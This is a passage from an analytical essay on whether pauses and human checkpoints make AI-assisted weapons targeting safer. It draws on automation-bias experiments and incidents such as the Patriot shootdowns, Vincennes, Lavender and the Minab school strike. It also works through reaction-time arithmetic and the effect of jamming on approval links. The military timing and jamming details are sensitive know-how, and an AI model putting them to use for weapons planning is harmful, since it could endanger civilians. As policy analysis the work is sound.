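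Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs. This gives some support to delays, though it doesn't prove that a wait works as well as making one's own choice first. However, their delay came before participants saw the suggestion, so that they could form their own view while they waited. Viteznik's delay comes after the operator has seen the target and the 94 percent score.

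A better design for the radar-hunting munition might have the operator type what they see in the camera picture before it shows them the software's label. If the operator typed "school" and the label was "radar site", the disagreement would be hard to miss. The operator might still decide that both were right because the radar stood beside the school, in which case proportionality would matter.

When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The hardest measure in these cases was finding both the right ingredient and the best substitute. People who enjoy effortful thinking improved on it from 2 to 11 percent, while those who enjoy it less went from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant gain.

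Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. Participants had to judge from limited information whether someone was dangerous, which is closer to targeting than choosing food is. This result is a reason to test any forcing design on military operators before relying on it.

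*AI Watchdog* also reports on five studies, with 731 participants, that tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Explanations did so only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently. In a weapon system, a photograph with the suspected radar circled would probably help the operator more than a page of technical reasons for the confidence score.

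Pauses may become less effective with repetition. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes how the effort of evaluating recommendations accumulates, and how doctors who receive too many alerts accept far fewer of them. A tired targeting officer might likewise reject good recommendations, or might approve everything. One remedy is for the software to abstain in some cases, so that the officer has fewer recommendations to evaluate. An army using this approach would have to accept that the software would sometimes abstain when there was a real target.

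### Mindful control and deliberation

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, wants to replace "meaningful human control" with "mindful human control". He objects that the existing phrase is vague and too passive, since an operator can have a kill switch and never think about using it. A mindful operator stays attentive and monitors their own thinking, noticing when they are too tired to decide well, are biased towards certain kinds of target, or lack the information they need.

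His most practical suggestion is a form of cognitive forcing. Before approving an autonomous attack, the operator would have to use other sources to check that no civilians are near the target. For the coastal radar, the approval button might stay locked until the operator had looked at recent pictures from a second aircraft and recorded what they showed. The length of the pause would then depend on how long the check took. A five-second minimum could still prevent the operator from unlocking the button without looking.

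The check depends on accurate sources. If the pictures and the munition's target list both rely on the same outdated map, they may agree and both be wrong. An operator who has found nobody in a hundred checks may also write "no civilians" without looking properly.

Holland Michel claims that mindfulness sets a measurable standard, but he doesn't explain how to measure it. A log can record that an operator kept a picture on screen for 40 seconds, but not what the operator was thinking. Holland Michel suggests that investigators could ask after an incident whether the operator was attentive and whether they trusted the AI uncritically. The idea probably works better in such investigations than as a rule in combat, although an investigator who knows that civilians died may struggle to judge fairly how the decision looked beforehand.

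Holland Michel also writes that "it is impossible to rush a mindful act". If so, weapons that require an answer within two or three seconds cannot meet his standard, and armies would have to give them up, exempt them or ignore the standard. He accepts that it may be too late to change the official term, but suggests that mindfulness can at least help judge whether control is meaningful.

Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute says he has proposed "meaningful human deliberation" instead of control, which would require human reasoning in any decision to use force. The wording matters because deliberation implies weighing reasons for and against, whereas a person can control a weapon with one button. A rule could require the operator to record the main reason against each strike and why it was not decisive. That would give investigators more to examine than a logged approval, but it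 would take time, and operators might learn to paste in the same sentence.

Deliberation may also have to start long before a weapon finds its target. Drinkall argues in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) that the debate about lethal autonomy risks overlooking the large language models that militaries are building into strategic decision-making. If planners have already decided, on the basis of such a model's output, that a coastal raid is necessary, an operator who thinks carefully about whether to strike one radar cannot correct that decision.

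The law sets part of what a person must do during a pause. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, holds that attackers must exhaust the required precautions before and during a proportionality assessment. An operator who finds the school next to the radar would therefore have to ask whether the strike could wait until evening, whether a smaller warhead would do, and whether the expected harm is excessive. Dorsey also worries that decision-support software encourages people to turn such judgements into calculations. A confidence score of 94 percent describes how well the target fits a profile and has no bearing on whether destroying the radar would justify the expected deaths of children.

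Some fights will be too fast for a pause. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people could deliberate in advance. They would set out in an "advance control directive" what an autonomous weapon may do in a future situation, and take responsibility for it when they write the directive. This gives people as long as they need to think, but Wallach rejects such advance delegation. A directive can cover only the changes that its writers foresee and the weapon can detect, so it could miss one like the change in Wallach's hospital example. A directive is easier to justify for shooting down missiles over an empty sea than for attacks near a town.

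### Can only people hesitate?

Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, give a moral reason for leaving the pause to a person. They argue that moral decisions are tied to the ability to hesitate, which only people have. A machine can run several checks before it fires, but it cannot stop to reflect on whether killing is right. They also warn that people who work with such machines may hesitate less, and call for a new human right to hesitation.

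One objection is that engineers can make a weapon wait. Arkin's ethical governor could block an attack, and a munition could circle whenever its software's confidence was low. Almeida and colleagues would answer that this is only another calculation. But people near the target need the weapon to hold fire, whatever the reason, and a program that reliably made it do so would protect them better than an operator who hesitated and then approved the strike.

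*Drone warfare with a moral code*, in Engelsberg Ideas, goes further and argues that machines could make moral reasoning easier to scrutinize. Commanders would assign weights to competing considerations, and the system would log how it applied them, so others could challenge and improve the weights. Nobody can do this with a decision a soldier made in three seconds under fire. The comparison is fair for a rushed approval, but much less so for an operator who has ten minutes and must write down reasons. A record of the weights also would not show that the system had mistaken a school for a barracks.

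Human hesitation matters most when an attack is lawful but may still be wrong. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Suppose the operator sees that the radar's young crew have stopped work and are packing to leave. They have not surrendered, so the law may still allow the strike. A person might decide to let them go even though a program that checks only for legality would let the strike proceed.

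Operators need more than time to show this kind of mercy. If commanders punish them for declining lawful strikes, a longer pause will only give them more time to worry about the consequences of refusing. Almeida and colleagues don't say who would hold the right to hesitation they propose or how anyone would enforce it. For a weapons operator, it would have to include permission to refuse a strike even if the software classified it as lawful and the lawyers and commander agreed, and few armies would readily grant that.

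## Do human checkpoints catch wrong targets?

Before a reviewer can show mercy or weigh proportionality, they have to notice when the machine has picked the wrong target. The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert. People can also wrongly reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

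### What the experiments found

Few experiments have tested automation bias on military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

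Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. That figure counts people who took good advice as well as bad, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. Participants relied on the adviser more in harder rounds and when the researchers described it as extensively tested, changing their answers more often in both cases.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with a predicted chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Giving operators only a short introduction to AI might therefore make them trust it more, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone.

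Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. But most participants were poor at the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, and random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Taking advice is sensible for someone who can't tell the aircraft apart, so the study provides little evidence about trained reviewers.

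Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied people closer to that group. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

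| | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row matters most for a checkpoint because it covers only the cases in which the AI was wrong. It counts cadets who gave up their first answer for the AI's wrong one. It doesn't count those who had already made the same mistake as the AI, and at a real checkpoint their errors would also have gone through. The figure therefore doesn't mean that cadets caught the other 92 percent of the AI's errors.

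Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less likely to think it more accurate than people. They were better at identifying aircraft and knew more about AI, but in the researchers' statistical model neither factor accounted for the gap. The gap could also reflect which cadets took part, since fewer than half of those invited did, or timing, since the public did the experiment in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

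The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is a good habit if the description is honest, but in this experiment the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was, because the researchers had set its accuracy at random.

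The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, they received it in roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the paper's count of 1,592. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which the person already agreed with the AI. In many of the "rejections", the person may have kept a right answer after the AI confirmed it.

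A real checkpoint would probably produce worse results than the experiment, for several reasons. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, whereas an operator usually sees the software's label first. The AI was also wrong far more often than any army should tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A targeting program that is right 99 times in a row may therefore leave its reviewer badly prepared for the hundredth target. Finally, no lives depended on the participants' answers, and the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission.

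Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on AI advice, which concluded that the designs that best reduce the bias make people check the machine's answer independently. That requires a second source of information, and in several real cases the human reviewers didn't have one or didn't use it.

The known cases overrepresent failures, because governments open inquiries after disasters, while an officer who turns down a bad target leaves little record. People do catch errors. The NATO planners called off their attack on the convoy in 1999, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. The cases below show some of the ways checkpoints fail, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

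### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and when no answer came, they fired in self-defence.

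A person therefore made the decision, and according to the inquiry the crew had about a minute to make it, much longer than the less than ten seconds Viteznik gives. More time would probably have helped, because the inquiry thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and a rule requiring them to wait would have seemed like an order to risk their lives.

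Better information might have saved the aircraft without any delay. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had incomplete information about nearby air traffic. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, and nobody had tailored them to the weapons Iraq was likely to use. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

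In the second shootdown, the human decision came at the wrong point. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. Extra seconds would have helped only if the crew had realised that they were in a veto window. An approval gate would have required them to decide whether to fire, although they might still have believed the false track.

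Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Changing that practice was the army's responsibility, and no operator could have done it during an attack.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew misidentified the airliner even though the ship's computer system had the correct data.

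The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The inquiry suggested that the crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation.

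Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the inquiry reported that Aegis could not distinguish one type of aircraft from another. It displayed the correct height and code, and the crew misread or misreported them, which differs from deciding to distrust the machine.

The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He could have held fire, but he needed correct information, which was already on board. A longer pause might have helped if someone had used it to read the altitude again, but another minute of listening to the same mistaken reports would have made him more certain. Fogarty's inquiry recommended changes to the displays, including showing an aircraft's altitude on the large screens that commanders watch.

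The case counts against the view that a person at the decision point is enough protection. It also supports the combination of software and human approval that Wallach favours, because a program that compared the spoken reports with the radar data could have warned the captain that the aircraft reported as descending was climbing.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They also reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

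The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify suspected terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who did not investigate this themselves, write in a footnote that the claim that reviews took seconds was "likely incorrect". They cite a *Washington Post* report from December 2024, and say that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. No public inquiry has settled the question, and the army has not released logs that would show how long reviewers took.

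If the officers' account is accurate, any remedy had to include more time to review each name. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or roughly 39 eight-hour days for a team of 20. That is slow, but an army could have staffed it. The reviewers would also have needed the intelligence behind each name, because confirming that a target is male doesn't show that he is a fighter.

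If the rival account is right, commanders made the decision that mattered earlier, when they chose how much uncertainty to accept. In that case, a reviewer could examine each file carefully, apply the army's threshold correctly and still approve many attacks on the wrong people. To prevent that, someone would need the authority to challenge the threshold, which a person checking individual names doesn't normally have.

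### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing a Bloomberg investigation. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. Within two weeks, two US officials said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

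The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's findings. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. No news outlet appears to have reported its release by early December, so most of what the public knows about the findings comes from anonymous officials.

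By their account, the error began years before anyone used AI. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and painted playground markings. Some American analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that the core preliminary finding was a targeting error caused by outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

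The site was still wrongly classified when it went into the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir, and it came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

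The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows that software decided on the attack by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. NDTV's headline attributes the attack to an AI "kill chain", which goes beyond what the officials it quotes said.

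Another account places more of the fault with people. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts may both be true, since they may concern different software or different staff, but they point to different remedies. Staff who wrongly assume that software checks for old data need to know what it does and doesn't check, while those who dismiss its warnings need a rule that stops the target from going forward until someone has dealt with the warnings.

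Time was short mainly because the United States had ordered an overwhelming assault, which left less time to settle the target list. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from deciding under attack, especially in an operation launched by choice. The Patriot crew thought they might die if they waited, but nobody reviewing a fixed building before the war had that reason to hurry.

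Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at a newer picture, because the database entry listed the site as a Guard facility. The Pentagon had specialists who map civilian surroundings and look for less harmful ways to strike, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to, although officials said a review could have reduced the risk to civilians. The lack of a review is the strongest case for making a checkpoint mandatory, provided that the reviewer has to consult an independent source, as Holland Michel proposes.

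Authority to refuse would probably have made less difference. No public account describes anyone who recognised the school, objected and was overruled. If CNN's sources are right, though, the power to hold a target until someone verified it might have helped whoever saw the warnings.

Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. Software may therefore catch this kind of error more easily than people can, but a person still has to act on the flag.

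An error in a database does not legally excuse the attackers. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

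### Who takes the blame?

If a reviewer often can't catch the error, a checkpoint may do little except determine who is blamed. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

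One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming pilot error overlooks how automation had shaped their skills before they had to take over at the worst moment.

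An approval gate could create a moral crumple zone by design. If an army gives an operator 20 seconds, a software label and a queue of targets, and a strike hits a school, the log records who pressed the button but not who set the pace, left the database uncorrected or decided that a second source was unnecessary. Kahn and colleagues, who are fairly optimistic about human reviewers, accept part of this argument. They write that if an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause is senior leaders' decisions, not one operator's bias.

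The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits Elish's description well, because the army had trained them to trust a system with poorly chosen criteria and had sent them to war without their communications equipment. The *Vincennes* fits less well, because its crew had accurate data and real control, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest human, because a military institution sometimes absorbs it and holds no one responsible.

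It is still unclear how responsibility for the Minab strike will be assigned. In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it had yet to establish who failed to verify the data. In July, an official told CNN, in a report carried by the Californian station KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Such an account could spread responsibility fairly among the people who shared it, or so thinly that nobody answers for the strike.

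There are still good reasons to have a named decision-maker despite Elish's criticism. As Amoroso and Tamburrini argue, a court needs someone it can hold responsible. A person who expects to have to explain a strike also has a reason to check the target carefully before approving it. Afterward, investigators can ask that person what was on the screen and why they ignored a warning, which they can't do with a weapon that chose its own target, even if it leaves data behind.

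Elish objects to blaming people for what they could not control. An army could meet much of that objection by holding named people responsible for more of the decisions. The operator would answer only for what they could see, had time to check and were free to refuse. The commander would answer for the length of the review, and the official who made the civilian-harm check optional would answer for that decision. An operator who approved a strike in 20 seconds because the procedure allowed no more would then have a defence, and whoever wrote the procedure would have to justify the time limit.

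US targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible, but this has little effect if outsiders can't find out what they decided. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send its final report on Minab to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon maintains it is still going on, so the 30 days might not begin for a long time.

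## What does a pause cost in fast combat?

A longer review of the Minab target list would have carried little risk for the United States, because buildings don't move. Waiting is riskier when the target may escape, and riskiest when the target is a weapon heading toward people. The time available to stop an incoming weapon is fairly easy to estimate.

### The time available

Divide the distance at which defenders detect a threat by its closing speed to get the time until impact. Then subtract the time their equipment needs to track the threat and the time it needs to intercept it:

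T = D/v − a − b

T is the time left for a person to decide, D is the distance at detection, v is the closing speed, a is the time for detection and tracking, and b is the time for interception.

Armed forces keep much of this data secret, but some figures are public. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) compiles open-source data on 28 systems. In automatic mode, the American Phalanx ship's gun detects a missile at 10 miles (16 km), locks its fire-control radar onto it at 5 miles (8 km) and opens fire at about 2 miles (3 km). The similar Dutch Goalkeeper takes five to six seconds to respond. These numbers come from websites about weapons, not from published tests.

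The table uses those distances for the two sea-skimming missiles and an assumed six-second response time for Phalanx. All the speeds are round, illustrative figures, as are the other inputs for the mortar round and the drone.

| Threat | Detected at | Closing speed | Time to impact | Needed by the equipment | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-tank rocket | 400 m | 300 m/s | 1.3 s | 0.3 s | 1 s |
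| Mortar round | 3 km | 120 m/s | 25 s | 10 s | 15 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, supersonic | 16 km | 800 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Sea-skimming missile, subsonic | 16 km | 300 m/s | 53 s | 16 s | 37 s |
| Slow attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 s | 20 s | 180 s |

A five-second pause fits every case except the rocket. A thirty-second pause fits only the drone and, barely, the slower missile.

These are favourable conditions. If Phalanx's crew could not start their review until the fire-control radar had locked on, they would have about 17 seconds with the slower missile and 6 with the faster one. Attackers also try to get closer before being detected. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01.44* (2022), a manual for short-range air defence, warns that cruise missiles and possibly drones will fly low behind terrain to stay hidden. A drone first detected 2 kilometres away would leave defenders 20 seconds.

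A mandatory pause adds to the delay from slow data links. ARI argues that a five-second delay would not be an entirely new burden, because American forces already work with late and buffered data. But if the data arrive four seconds late and the operator must then wait five, the threat is nine seconds closer.

Defenders may not have even the one second that the table gives for the rocket. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covers active protection systems, which defend armoured vehicles by firing at incoming rockets and missiles. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could reportedly stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 90 metres in those 300 milliseconds, so the 400-metre minimum probably allows for more than the reaction time. During a five-second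 pause, the missile would travel 1.5 kilometres.

The threats that leave the least time to decide usually need the least identification. For example, no civilian object flies at a tank at 300 metres a second. A slow object could be a friendly drone or a light aircraft, but the crew has longer to identify it. The hard cases are objects that are both fast and ambiguous, such as a jet flying towards an air-defence battery.

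Israel's Iron Dome shows how a short decision window works when the suspected target is only a projectile. In March 2018 it mistakenly fired three salvos in response to heavy machine-gun fire in Gaza. Watts and Bode quote the commander of Israel's air defences, Zvika Haimovich, who blamed "system over-sensitivity" and said that "we had five seconds to decide". Five seconds is the minimum ARI proposes, and it did not prevent the mistake. But the mistake used up interceptors, whereas holding fire against a real rocket could have killed people in the Israeli community it seemed to be approaching. Haimovich accepted that maximising defence "carries a price".

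### How crews and machines share the work

Armies have adjusted the human role to these time limits, though not always sensibly. The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system has the smallest role. SIPRI identified 17 models of these systems, all designed to detect, select and attack incoming projectiles without human approval. The crew can override the system or switch it off, but not in time to stop a particular shot, so their main decision is whether to turn it on. That decision matters because many of these systems use explosive rounds that can injure soldiers or civilians nearby.

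Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds over a base have a little longer to react. The American version is a Phalanx mounted on a trailer. According to the U.S. Army, its radar detects threats early in flight and passes them on for tracking only if they endanger the protected area. Other radars, including one with a range of about 7.5 kilometres, predict where each round will land, and a linked system sounds a warning in the danger zone. The extra seconds are probably more useful to people taking cover than to an operator confirming that the target is a mortar round.

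At sea, Phalanx fires based on whether an object is getting closer, whether its path will hit the ship and how fast it is moving, according to SIPRI. The crew can adjust the range of speeds an object must fall within to be attacked. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the US Navy, Kunstmann (2025) explains that designers meant such guns to respond faster than people can react.

Later models of the same gun have control stations where operators can watch and identify slower targets, such as a helicopter or small boat, before firing. Treating these targets differently is sensible because a boat gives operators more time than a missile does and may have fishermen in it.

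Both automatic and manual control have failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett* malfunctioned while defending the battleship USS *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx, under manual control, shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. A review board found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

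Aegis handles both attack and defence, but SIPRI reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. A person therefore still approves the other engagements, where there is usually more time and more doubt.

Patriot offers a cruder choice between an approval gate (semi-automatic mode) and a veto window (automatic mode), though an operator can also abort the missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where a crew can influence what the computer does. Hawley thinks crews need automatic mode against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to direct.

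The closest thing to a field trial of a pause came in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. After the first accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. This improvised pause did not prevent the second accident, and the US Air Force then required the batteries to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence.

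Hawley writes that requiring permission to fire "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. No one died because of the rule, since no further ballistic missiles came, but he attributes that to luck. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, so the rule prevented more mistaken launches but left no evidence of how well the people giving permission would have told good targets from bad ones.

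### When many targets arrive at once

A crew may have time to check any one target but not all of them. Suppose 30 targets appear over 60 seconds, and each takes 10 seconds to review. That makes 300 seconds of work in 60 seconds, so the crew needs five reviewers who do nothing else.

Five reviewers is also the minimum, and it is enough only if the targets arrive evenly and no two people review the same one. If all 30 appear together and each needs an answer within 30 seconds, one person can review only three, so the crew needs ten reviewers. If each review takes the full 30 seconds, the crew needs 30.

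Patriot has far fewer people than that, with three operating its control station. The system can reportedly track up to 100 targets and guide nine missiles at once. If the three shared the work equally, they could review nine targets in 30 seconds, which might be manageable, but reviewing 100 would take more than five minutes.

The reviewers would also spend most of their time waiting. After the 2003 accidents, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Keeping five reviewers on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take at least 15 people, most of whom would never see an attack. Hawley thinks it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise such systems reliably.

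Commanders can reduce the number of decisions by letting one cover a group of targets, such as 30 rockets from the same launcher falling towards the same base. The software could also refer only doubtful targets to a person, provided it can identify which ones are doubtful. The computer that misclassified an allied jet as a missile in 2003 might have treated it as a clear case and not referred it.

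Group approval is much harder to justify in attacks on ground targets. If a swarm of munitions detects 30 vehicles, one may be an ambulance, and an operator who approves the whole group has not checked each vehicle. The attacker usually controls how many targets need a decision in the same minute, so the shortage of reviewers is a reason to send fewer munitions at a time.

### Jamming and the last 500 metres

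A ship's crew can approve a shot through a cable because the gun is on the ship. A person approving an attack by a distant drone needs a working two-way radio link, so that the drone can send a picture or report and receive the operator's approval.

The link between a drone and its operator is usually weakest near the target. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer is 20 times closer, so its signal reaches the drone 400 times stronger. Directional antennas and changing frequency help, but the drone still flies away from the operator and towards the enemy. As it descends, hills, trees and buildings may also block the operator's signal.

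An approval gate placed just before impact therefore requires a reply from the operator when it is least likely to reach the drone. This gives Ukraine and Russia a strong reason to automate the last stretch of flight, about the final 500 metres on many drones. Typically, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and software then keeps the camera on the target and steers the drone.

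The pilot has still approved the target, but earlier. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the pilot marked an armoured vehicle in an empty field, little is likely to change in that time. On a busy road, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel nearly 280 metres and end up beside the target when the pilot can no longer call the drone off.

If the software aborts when it loses sight of the target, the person's decision still governs the attack. If it looks for another vehicle of the same kind instead, it is choosing a target itself, even though the hardware and the 500 metres are unchanged. A rule could allow aborting and forbid searching for a new target with little loss of protection against jamming.

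Makers of this software have a commercial reason to claim high hit rates, and their claims are hard to interpret. A company could leave out drones lost before the final stretch, or compare experienced pilots using the software with beginners flying without it. It may also count a strike on a decoy as a hit. To judge what it loses by requiring a human check, an army would need to know how often drones hit the object the pilot chose and how often they hit something else, both with and without a working link.

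Besides automation, both armies counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries pictures and commands without radio. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot watch and abort almost until impact. An army that says jamming makes human approval impossible should have to explain why a cable would not work for that mission.

A lost link is easier to accept when the weapon can safely do nothing. Published details suggest that Israel's Trophy active protection system, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, shuts down if it loses contact with its operator. An enemy could jam the link and then fire a rocket, but the army would lose only an empty vehicle.

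### When does a pause pay?

Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on how often it prevents a wrong attack and how often it spoils a right one. A simple test compares the two. A pause pays when

p·c·H > (1 − p)·[f + (1 − f)·d]·V

The left side is the harm prevented, where p is the chance that the proposed target is wrong, c is the chance that the review catches the error, and H is the harm avoided by catching it.

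The right side is the military value lost. The chance that the target is valid is 1 − p. The reviewer refuses a valid attack with probability f. The delay causes a share d of the valid attacks the reviewer allows to fail, for instance because the target drives away or the missile arrives. V is the value of a successful attack, which for a defensive weapon includes the lives it saves.

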